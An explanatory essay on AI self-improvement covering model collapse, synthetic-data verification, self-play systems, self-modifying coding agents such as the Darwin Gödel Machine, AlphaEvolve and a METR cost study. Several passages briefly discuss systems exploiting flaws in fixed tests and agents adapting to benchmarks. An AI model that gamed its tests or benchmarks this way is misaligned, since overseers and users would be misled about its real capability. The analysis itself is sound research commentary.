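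Finally, Chollet says self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Science produces tools for better science, but he thinks its progress is roughly linear because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy as evidence that people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly agrees that physics, mathematics and medicine have not sped up recently, but blames bureaucracy and perhaps a dwindling supply of new physics. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of Chollet's essay but thought science had been accelerating because it uses its own results.

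On this last point, the experiments look more like Chollet's description. Strength at Hex levelled off at perfect play, the original POET ran out of new courses, and the enhanced version added them at a steady or slightly falling rate. However, none of these programs could improve its own learning algorithm, the step Good's argument depends on.

Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass people at reasoning and scientific investigation as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. The analogy is weaker for science because no set of rules can immediately determine whether a theory about how cells work is correct, as Go's rules determine the winner of every game. Testing such a theory may take months in a laboratory. Self-play could still transfer well to fields where answers can be checked quickly and reliably, such as mathematics with a computer proof checker.

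### Is open-endedness necessary for superhuman AI?

Hughes and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from many of the same examples. They call a system open-ended if its products remain both novel and learnable to some observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the product that appears at time T, after studying everything up to time t. The products are novel if, for any T later than t, there is always a still later T′ for which

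ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

They are learnable if studying for longer, up to some t′ between t and T, always reduces the error:

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Static on a television is learnable, but it stops being novel once the observer knows it is random. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static stays novel, but the observer can't use the earlier kinds to predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to find solutions that people have not found, because it would outperform every person at a wide range of tasks. People make discoveries by guessing, testing and building on the results. Hughes and colleagues think a fixed dataset is unlikely to teach this, because records rarely capture the whole process. AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, who could learn from its moves and still lose to its next version, but only at Go. The large language models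 of 2024 had more breadth, but they had learned from fixed datasets, which contain a finite amount of novelty for anyone able to model them. Hughes and colleagues concluded that superhuman AI would need both breadth and open-endedness, and they expected progress from training on ever more existing data to level off soon.

The claim about fixed data is plausible, and Hex is a small example of how a fixed source of challenges runs out. The claim that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI is harder to accept, because the full definition by Hughes and colleagues requires the observer to keep learning. They point out that a system would stop being open-ended for people once its products became too complex for them to understand. Such a system could still be superhuman. Continued novelty may therefore be necessary for superhuman AI, while learnability matters more for whether people can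 oversee it and use what it finds.

They also acknowledge that a language model's data is not completely fixed, since developers retrain models on new material, including some from the models' own conversations. They suggest that a model could in principle recombine what it knows without end if it had some external measure of whether the results were valid.

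## Language models trained on their own output

The extreme case of a system that learns from its own output is a program with unlimited computing power but no environment. A short proof shows that, by one measure, the complexity of such a program can hardly grow. The implications for real models are much harder to determine.

### A program with no input

Take a deterministic program that is a million bits long, including its starting data. Anyone who has the program can reproduce its state after t steps by running it and stopping at step t. A complete description of that state therefore needs only the program, the number t and a short instruction to stop there. In binary, t has about log₂ t digits, so

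K(state after t steps) ≤ K(program) + log₂ t + a small constant

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest program's length. A machine performing a quintillion steps per second would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. By then, the description would have grown from a million bits to at most about 1,000,100.

The bound also applies to digital evolution if the mutations come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure whose output only looks random. The simulator, its settings and one starting number then determine every organism in the run.

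A program that flips real coins can exceed the bound, because each flip can add a bit, but the added bits are noise. In *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson therefore considers a measure called sophistication, which ignores noise. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. A million zeros have low sophistication, and so do a million coin flips, because they are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which a short program can describe. But the sophistication of the coin-flipping program's state hardly grows either, because the program's rules and the number t describe the set of all states it could have reached after t steps, and its actual state is almost always a typical member of that set.

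### Short descriptions that take a long time to unfold

The bound does not account for how long it takes to rebuild the state from its description. For example, perfect play at Hex can be described very briefly as trying every possible continuation and choosing a winning one. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a network that has mastered the game adds almost nothing to the rules and that description, but only the network can play a good move within a second.

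Noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity, so a higher value does not make a system better at anything. The proof does not rule out improvement in closed systems, because it does not show that improvement requires higher Kolmogorov complexity.

The physicist Charles Bennett instead proposed measuring the computation needed to produce an object. Its "logical depth", which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), is roughly the time its shortest description takes to produce it. More exactly, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than necessary. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The resulting plants and animals would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth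 as the real ones.

Depth can grow inside a closed program, but only slowly. Bennett calls this the slow growth law and illustrates it with a flask of sterile nutrient. One bacterium can fill the flask with descendants overnight. This uses a lot of energy but adds little depth, because the first cell already contained the result of a long history. Without that cell, the nutrient would almost certainly not turn into bacteria.

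Depth also needs more than energy to build up. In Bennett's account, the sun's hot, turbulent gas soon erases details of its past, such as where its sunspots were, whereas the solid Earth can preserve traces of its history and build on them.

If depth is the right measure, computing time is what a closed system needs to grow, which gives some support to the first of the three disputed answers. But Aaronson doubts that depth captures everything people mean by complexity. Milk swirling into coffee looks complex, yet a program can draw it quickly once it has a description of the boundaries between the two. He prefers to keep measuring the length of descriptions, but to count only those that a computer can quickly turn into the thing described. This removes the logarithmic bound, because a description that replays the whole history from the start takes too long to run.

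### Measuring what a limited learner can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into something researchers can estimate for real data. They ask what an observer with a computing budget T could learn from a dataset X. Among all programs that run within the budget, they look for the program P that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode X with the help of P

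For the best program, the first term is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that the observer can extract. The second is what remains unpredictable. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than guessing. A repeated pattern also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. A neural network's training curve gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. The more the network's prediction error falls during training, and the longer this takes, the more structure it has absorbed.

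Finzi and colleagues tested whether computation alone can create such structure. They used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They gave their models a random row of 64 cells, and the models had to predict the row after 48 updates. The three rules they compared are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

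| Rule | What the models learned | What stayed unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Very little, because the pattern is simple | Very little |
| 30 | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |
| 54 | A lot, and more with further training | A moderate amount |

A closed process can produce material worth learning from, but computing time does not guarantee it. Rule 30 uses as much computation as rule 54 but produces only noise. Finzi and colleagues regard AlphaZero as similar to rule 54, because in both a short program produces megabytes of useful structure.

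More compute can also reduce the structure a model learns. In another test with rule 54, models with limited compute learned more and more shortcuts about moving shapes and their collisions. Above a certain compute budget, models that worked through the intermediate rows did better, probably because they had found the short exact rule, and their epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much a model learns, whether or not it helps with a particular task.

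### Zenil's case against closed loops

Finzi and colleagues make room for systems that learn from what they compute. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, argues that a system relying more and more on its own output must degenerate. Let P be the distribution of real data and Q the distribution of what the current model produces, and let α be the share of the training signal that comes from outside. The next model then learns from the mixture

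αP + (1 − α)Q

Suppose α stays at 10 percent and every model fits its training mixture perfectly. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and reality, so 12 percent of the original gap is left after 20 rounds. If α shrinks towards zero, nothing corrects the models' errors, and two kinds of damage build up. Rare items disappear because samples are finite. A phrase that makes up one in 10,000 of a model's sentences has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, and once a model has stopped producing it, no successor can learn it from that model. Sampling errors also accumulate, so the average of the model's output drifts from the truth.

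Zenil applies this to the "singularity", a future in which machine intelligence grows explosively. He argues that people who predict it usually imagine a system that needs less and less outside help, which he equates with α going to zero.

That equation is the weakest step. Zenil counts as outside signal anything whose correctness does not depend on the model, including results from simulations and external checkers. A model that writes programs and tests them by running them may need no people, but its α is well above zero. The theorem covers only systems cut off from every independent test, which few forecasts of rapid AI progress describe. Zenil agrees that it does not cover self-play under fixed rules.

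He also relies on the data processing inequality, which implies that retraining a model on its own samples cannot increase its information about the real world. The theorem is correct, but like the bound on closed programs, it does not account for computing time. A model can contain information that becomes usable only after more computation.

In the first of his experiments, Zenil chose 48 target rules from a list of 11,250 short rules for generating binary sequences. His programs saw the first 16 digits of each sequence and had to predict the next 64. He then let the programs search through longer and longer rules without giving them more digits. The most accurate search method came to predict 75 percent of the digits correctly, while a small neural network trained on the same 16 digits got 54 percent right, barely better than guessing. Extra search therefore improved the predictions without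 new observations, although the list of candidate rules was also valuable information.

The second experiment compared three ways of adding evidence over 14 rounds, starting from eight observed digits.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 54% | 2% |
| The true sequence, at a random position | 99% | 88% |
| The true sequence, where the program was most uncertain | 100% | 100% |

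In all three versions, the program's chosen rule agreed with all the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency did not reveal that the closed loop was stuck. The comparison makes checking look more useful than it is, because what Zenil calls a verifier supplied the true digits, which were new data. A checker that only accepts or rejects the program's guesses gives it less information, unless there are only two possible answers.

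### Model collapse and the data that prevents it

Public worry about closed loops comes mostly from experiments on "model collapse". *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made the term widely known. In a 2023 version of this work, the researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. They distinguished early collapse, in which models lose rare cases, from late collapse, in which the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

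Earlier experiments had replaced the existing data with each model's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) instead added each model's output to the existing data, and the collapse no longer occurred.

A calculation shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose each model only estimates an average from a batch of observations and then generates a batch for the next model. The table gives the last model's expected squared error, with the first model's error set to 1.

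| Models in a row | Latest output only, equal batches | Latest output only, each batch twice the last | All data kept, equal batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.63 |

If each new batch of data replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error. If all the data stays in the pool instead, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of it, so it adds a hundredth as much squared error as the first batch. The total squared error can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, times what the first batch added.

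The middle column shows that larger samples can also limit the damage, so compute can replace retained data in this example. But the tenth batch would have to be 512 times as large as the first, which soon becomes impractical, while keeping the old data requires only storage. None of the three methods makes the last model better than the first.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. For example, two groups disagreed about a graph in which an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while the other said it wasn't collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the error of Shumailov's language models rose at first, then fell, and settled between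 12.5 and 50 percent above its starting level.

They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete their data after every round, which no leading laboratory does. This is a persuasive answer to fears of total failure, but unchecked synthetic data can still do harm. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on a growing mix of real and synthetic data still ends up worse than one trained on the real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That is compatible with Gerstgrasser's finding, since a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

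Schaeffer and colleagues take the loss of rare cases seriously, and researchers are still working on it. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) is an attempt to forecast this loss from a single round of training.

### Why checking can produce improvement

To improve by training on its own output, a model needs a way to select the good output. This is possible because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of a 200-digit number is very hard, but multiplying them to check takes a fraction of a second.

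Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. With 16 attempts at a problem, it has a 97 percent chance of solving it at least once. If a perfect checker picks out the correct attempts, the developer can train the model on them, and it learns to solve on the first attempt problems that previously took it many.

A less reliable checker weakens the effect considerably. If the model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

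pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 20 percent to 69 percent. On harder problems, where the model is right only 1 percent of the time, the same checker raises the share to 8 percent, so most of the training data is still wrong. A checker that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate doesn't change the share at all. Extra compute produces more attempts and so more accepted answers, but the share that are correct rises only with a better checker or a better model.

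*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which filtered synthetic data worked much better than unfiltered data and, in some settings, better than the complete human-written dataset. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes a program that draws handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, its digits had badly degraded and lost their variety, while a version whose output went through a checker drew clear ones.

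The same paper analyses the long-run effect of this process in a simple statistical model. Filtering improves the model's estimate at first, but the estimate eventually converges on the knowledge built into the checker, so the model acquires any systematic error the checker has. This resembles Jones's results in Hex, where more compute helped until play was perfect, except that here the limit is the quality of the checker.

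Letting a model judge its own work is the obvious way to avoid needing an outside checker. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to do this and concludes that the gains usually stop after a few rounds and that models often fail to correct their own mistakes. Training a separate model as a judge helps only as far as that judge is reliable. Zenil warns that a judge trained on the system's own output can degenerate along with the system, while a fixed but crude test encourages the system to exploit the test's flaws.

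### Models that set their own problems

Even with a way to check its answers, a model needs problems to solve. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which one language model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. To solve a puzzle, the model must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code shows whether the puzzle is valid and whether the answer is right.

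In Absolute Zero, a language model sets itself puzzles and is rewarded both for solving them and for setting good ones. The reward for setting a puzzle is one minus the model's average success rate on it, or zero if every attempt fails. Puzzles it always solves also earn nothing, so the model learns to set hard but solvable ones, much as POET chose its obstacle courses. Although this stage of training used no human-written problems, the model performed better overall on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of them.

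The name Absolute Zero overstates the system's independence, because it began with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text and used the computer that ran the code as an exact evaluator. The system is therefore evidence that a model can supply its own challenges, but not that it can do without outside information and evaluation.

R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced later that year, removed the exact evaluator. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, answers each of them several times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when about half the Solver's answers agree with the most common one, which suggests that the problem is at the edge of the Solver's ability. A four-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose by about 6.5 points.

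As the problems got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the Solver already has. If it chooses correctly between two answers 60 percent of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right 73 percent of the time. If it chooses correctly only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right just 27 percent of the time, and training on the result makes the model worse. More votes strengthen both effects. In R-Zero, the supply of challenges therefore kept growing while the evaluator got worse, and extra compute could not fix the evaluator.

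### The supply of human text

Self-made problems have become more attractive because the supply of new human text is limited. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Meta trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that developers would start training on all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, it had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026.

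The Llama 3 dataset was about a twentieth of the estimated stock. If datasets grew twice more by the same factor as from Llama 2 to Llama 3, they would exceed it. Leading developers now seldom publish how much text they use, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much is left. But the period in which the stock was forecast to run out has begun, and in early 2026 Finzi and colleagues described high-quality internet data as becoming exhausted.

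Running out of new text does not stop progress at once, since developers can use the same text more than once, select it better or rewrite it. But it limits what more compute can achieve. Finzi and colleagues calculate that, for data whose prediction errors follow the usual scaling laws, the structure a model can extract with unlimited compute is proportional to

D^(1 − β)

where D is the number of tokens and β describes how quickly the error falls as the data grows. If β were 0.3, doubling the data would raise the maximum by 62 percent. With the data fixed, more compute brings a model closer to this maximum but does not raise it.

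The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Finzi and colleagues estimate that text contains much more learnable structure per token than images do. More than 99 percent of the information in the image collection they tested was unpredictable detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Large reserves of pictures and video may therefore be a poor replacement for text.

### Buying problems and evaluators

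Developers now pay for a different kind of outside information in the form of training environments, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software with tasks to complete and a way of scoring the result. One might be a copy of an online shop in which an agent has to process a refund, or a broken program with tests that show whether a repair works. Lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists also write tasks from their own fields, with instructions for marking the answers.

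Such environments now have their own market. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on them over the following year. Spending on that scale makes money hard to separate from the other inputs, because money now buys challenges and evaluators as well as chips. But it can buy reliable evaluators only for questions whose answers an expert already knows how to judge.

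The scores themselves carry little information. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit, and it gives that much only when passing and failing are equally likely. When a model passes 1 percent of the time, an attempt yields 0.08 of a bit on average. A page of text contains hundreds of words, and the model can learn from predicting each one. Much of the information a developer buys is therefore in the tasks, the simulated environments and the written marking schemes, which record how experts do their work.

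Once a model passes every task in a purchased environment, it learns almost nothing from more attempts, as with Avida's fixed list of rewarded functions. The developer then has to buy harder tasks or find a way to generate them.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that most of what people call algorithmic progress is due to better data. Algorithmic progress usually means that developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Millidge says the basic design of language models has changed fairly little in recent years, while developers have become much better at filtering text, rewriting it and generating new examples.

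Experiments with chess data support part of this claim. Finzi and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train models on records of the same games in two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to work out how the players reached that position. Models trained on it predicted their training data less well but were clearly better at a new task, judging which side had the advantage.

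One objection is that some of the largest gains did not come from better data. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, replaced designs that made worse use of large amounts of compute. Developers also discovered that they had been making models too large for the amount of training text. Millidge's claim is more convincing for the years since those changes than for the whole history of language models.

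Producing better data also often takes compute and better models. Filtering a trillion words with a language model takes a lot of computation, and so does generating 16 attempts at every problem. If a small model learns from the output of a large one, its training may look very efficient because the calculation leaves out the compute that went into the large one. Part of what Millidge calls data progress may therefore come from compute used elsewhere.

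Some of the gain may also come from training examples that resemble benchmark questions, which can raise the score without making the model more capable at other work. A fairer test would be to train an old design on new data and a new design on old data, with the same compute, and compare them on tasks that neither dataset was built to teach.

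## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model instructions and lets it run commands, edit files and retry after a failure. Because the scaffold is software, an agent that repairs other people's software can also modify its own scaffold, without changing the model's weights as training does. The studies below measure capability, mostly as the share of programming tasks an agent solves, rather than how complex its code becomes.

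### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change will help. For practical AI systems, such proofs are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple agent and repeats four steps:

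1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts tasks from a coding benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even when it does worse than its parent.

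The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four working children gets a selection weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 percent and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the weaker agent. Favoring agents with fewer children spreads the search over many lineages.

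On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, 80 rounds raised the best score from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The original agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants could edit a few lines at a time. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

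Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one component removed or altered. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the original agent scored 14 percent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent continues | 23.0% | 14.0% |

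Removing the archive did the most damage, because one bad change then handicapped every later version. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, much as the path to EQU in Avida included a harmful mutation. Self-modification also mattered, since 51 percent of the children could still edit code when agents modified themselves, compared with 33 percent when the original agent made every change.

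The versions ran for the same number of rounds, but the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full system. Part of the difference probably comes from testing, since only children that could still edit code went on to the longer tests, and 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Without self-modification, the gains tapered off early, so spending another $12,000 might not have closed the performance gap with the full system, but none of the runs tested this.

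### The parts the agents could not change

The agents never changed the language model's weights, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents or the diagnosis step. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore treats the model and the test feedback as outside resources, and only the agents' code and the archive as part of the changing system.

Zhang and colleagues tried the original and the evolved SWE-bench scaffolds with other models, which shows how much depended on the fixed model.

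| Language model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used during evolution) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original scaffold, but scored 9.5 points higher with the evolved scaffold. The better model therefore helped here only when combined with the better scaffold. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. It more than doubled the score of o3-mini, the model used to test it, but added only about one point with either Claude model.

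*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that frozen weights put a ceiling on what changes to the scaffold can achieve, and that running more agents on the same frozen models doesn't raise it. The supporting theorem shows only that gains must eventually shrink if quality has a maximum. If quality starts at 0.2 and can't exceed 1, later gains can't total more than 0.8. The theorem doesn't show how close a particular agent is to its ceiling, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether a longer run would have kept improving. Rewriting the model's own training code would remove the limit set by frozen weights, but they left that for later work because training a model takes so much compute.

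### Better feedback and editable improvement procedures

Several successors changed how the search works. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which researchers at KAUST, a Saudi university, introduced in 2025. This system chooses which agents to modify by the success of all their descendants, because an agent that scores well may still be bad at producing improved versions of itself.

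*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) kept that rule but changed the evidence used for each edit. Earlier systems based an edit on one failed task. This one can also compare an agent's logs from two tasks, or the logs of two agents from different lineages that attempted the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is broken. Picking a part at random finds the fault 20 percent of the time. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only two parts, picking one of those two finds it 50 percent of the time.

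Liu and colleagues gave the Huxley and Mendel versions the same language model and allowed each 200 task attempts and 24 edits. On a set of about 60 Polyglot tasks, both started at 50.8 percent. The Huxley version reached 77.9 percent in 44 hours and the Mendel version 93.2 percent in 40 hours, on the same number of chips. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3 percent, and the Huxley version reached 73.3 percent and the Mendel version 78.3 percent. The extra comparisons reused existing logs, so the Mendel version improved more with the same compute because it extracted more information from each test. But Liu and colleagues had the resources for only a few repeat runs, and people designed the new kinds of comparison.

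*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can redesign more of its own improvement procedure than the Darwin Gödel Machine could. In the earlier system, people had written the diagnosis step specifically for coding. A hyperagent is a single program that solves tasks and proposes changes to itself, and it can edit the code for both. The tools these agents built for themselves included a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

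This brought no advantage on the Polyglot subset, where scores rose from 14 to 34 percent, against 38 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It did help in other fields. When the task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the original Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero and the hyperagents 71 percent. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 59 percent, and the hyperagents' lead over it was not statistically significant. The starting score of zero also exaggerates the progress, since the first agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

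The researchers also tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure and allowed 50 rounds of changes to the grading code. The typical score stayed at zero with the original procedure but reached 62 percent with the evolved one, even when the grading code started from scratch, so some of what had evolved was not specific to paper review or robotics.

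But the head start largely disappeared in a longer comparison. When the improvement procedure could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64 percent and those without it reached 61 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In this case, a better improvement procedure sped up progress without clearly raising the final level. The language model, tasks and evaluation method were still fixed, so *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

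### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, rewrites other programs instead of its own scaffold. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores any version of it. Gemini language models propose edits, the scoring program tests each result, and the best versions become the starting points for further edits.

The automatic evaluator makes this possible, because the system produces far more candidates than people could judge. A computer can easily score code that multiplies matrices by checking the answer and timing the run. It can test a rule for assigning jobs to machines in a simulation of past workloads. AlphaEvolve cannot do much with a question such as whether a research direction is promising, unless someone first turns it into something a program can measure.

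Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that AlphaEvolve found a better scheduling rule, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster. According to Google DeepMind, the faster code shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent, which is consistent with the 23 percent figure if that code took up roughly 5 percent of training time. AlphaEvolve therefore helped train successors of the models it relies on, which makes it part of a larger self-modifying system, but each such discovery yields its gain only once.

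Other systems used the same approach in 2026. TTT-Discover, which trains its model while it works on a problem, rewrote a routine used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold to run over 15 percent faster than the best human-written version. In March, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on the training code of a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes, testing each with a training run of about five minutes, and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by about 11 percent.

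### An apple tree with a short robot

These results leave open what happens when someone spends ten times as much. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. An agent picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) e^(−hH)

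where λ is the share within the agent's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are how quickly each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the agent can reach 40. Per thousand dollars, the agent picks at a rate of 1 and people pick at a rate of 0.1. The table shows how many apples each budget yields.

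| Budget | Agent only | People only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| $2,000 | 35 | 18 | 35 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 | 52 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 | 71 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 | 89 |

The agent is far better value at first, but beyond about $5,000 it has almost nothing left to pick. The best plan is to stop paying for the agent earlier still, when another dollar spent on people would yield just as much. This happens at

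A = (1/a) ln[λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h)]

which is about $1,800 here. All further money should go to people, however large the budget. Running a second copy of the agent doesn't help, because it would look for the same 40 apples.

A more capable model can reach higher branches, so in this version progress should speed up after each release and then return to the human pace. In a second version, the apples also make the next robot taller. Suppose one more centimetre of reach brings three more apples within range, and each apple adds 0.4 centimetres to the next robot. The next robot then gains 1.2 centimetres and the one after it 1.44, so growth speeds up without human help. If each apple adds only 0.3 centimetres, the gains shrink with each generation. Growth therefore depends on how densely the apples grow at the height the robots have reached.

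The model is deliberately simple. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that its tree never grows new apples, whereas a human discovery often opens up a series of smaller improvements that an agent could make. The model also leaves out people who use agents as assistants. Still, it explains how an agent can beat experts on a small budget and lose to them on a large one.

### $10,000 on the NanoGPT speedrun

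METR (2026) tested this pattern in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the expert only at budgets below this horizon.

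Interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the effort behind each record both suggested that a 1 percent improvement took very roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost barely changed as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half.

METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 over five days, with access to 32 chips. Every run started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds.

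| Model | Speed-up after rechecking | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 |

At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought about 4 percent. This figure leaves out computing costs, but these were small. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For the agents, however, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better-designed scaffold would make the same gains cheaper, but doubts it would make the largest gain much bigger.

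The newer models' gains kept rising as budgets reached thousands of dollars. The growth was roughly logarithmic, like that of complexity in Geb, with each doubling of the budget adding about the same amount.

The horizons are uncertain because they depend on an estimate of what a 1 percent improvement costs in human work. If it costs $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The starting program already contained some AI-made improvements, which left fewer for the agents to find. The study covers only models from mid-2026 and earlier, working alone on one small problem, so it is better evidence about how returns diminish than about how far the newest agents can get.

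### When the test is the limit

In all these systems, the benchmark determines which variants leave descendants, as survival does in nature. Agents therefore adapt to the benchmark, whether or not it measures what their designers care about. Extra compute can correct some of a benchmark's faults but not others.

Chance can distort agents' scores, but more compute can correct this. Suppose 80 agents are equally good and each has a 50 percent chance of solving any task. If each attempts 60 tasks, the top scorer will typically solve about 65 percent and look like a breakthrough. With 200 tasks each, the top score falls to about 59 percent. METR found the same effect in its NanoGPT runs, where GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until the researchers repeated the measurements. They did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as an improvement, which costs money but works.

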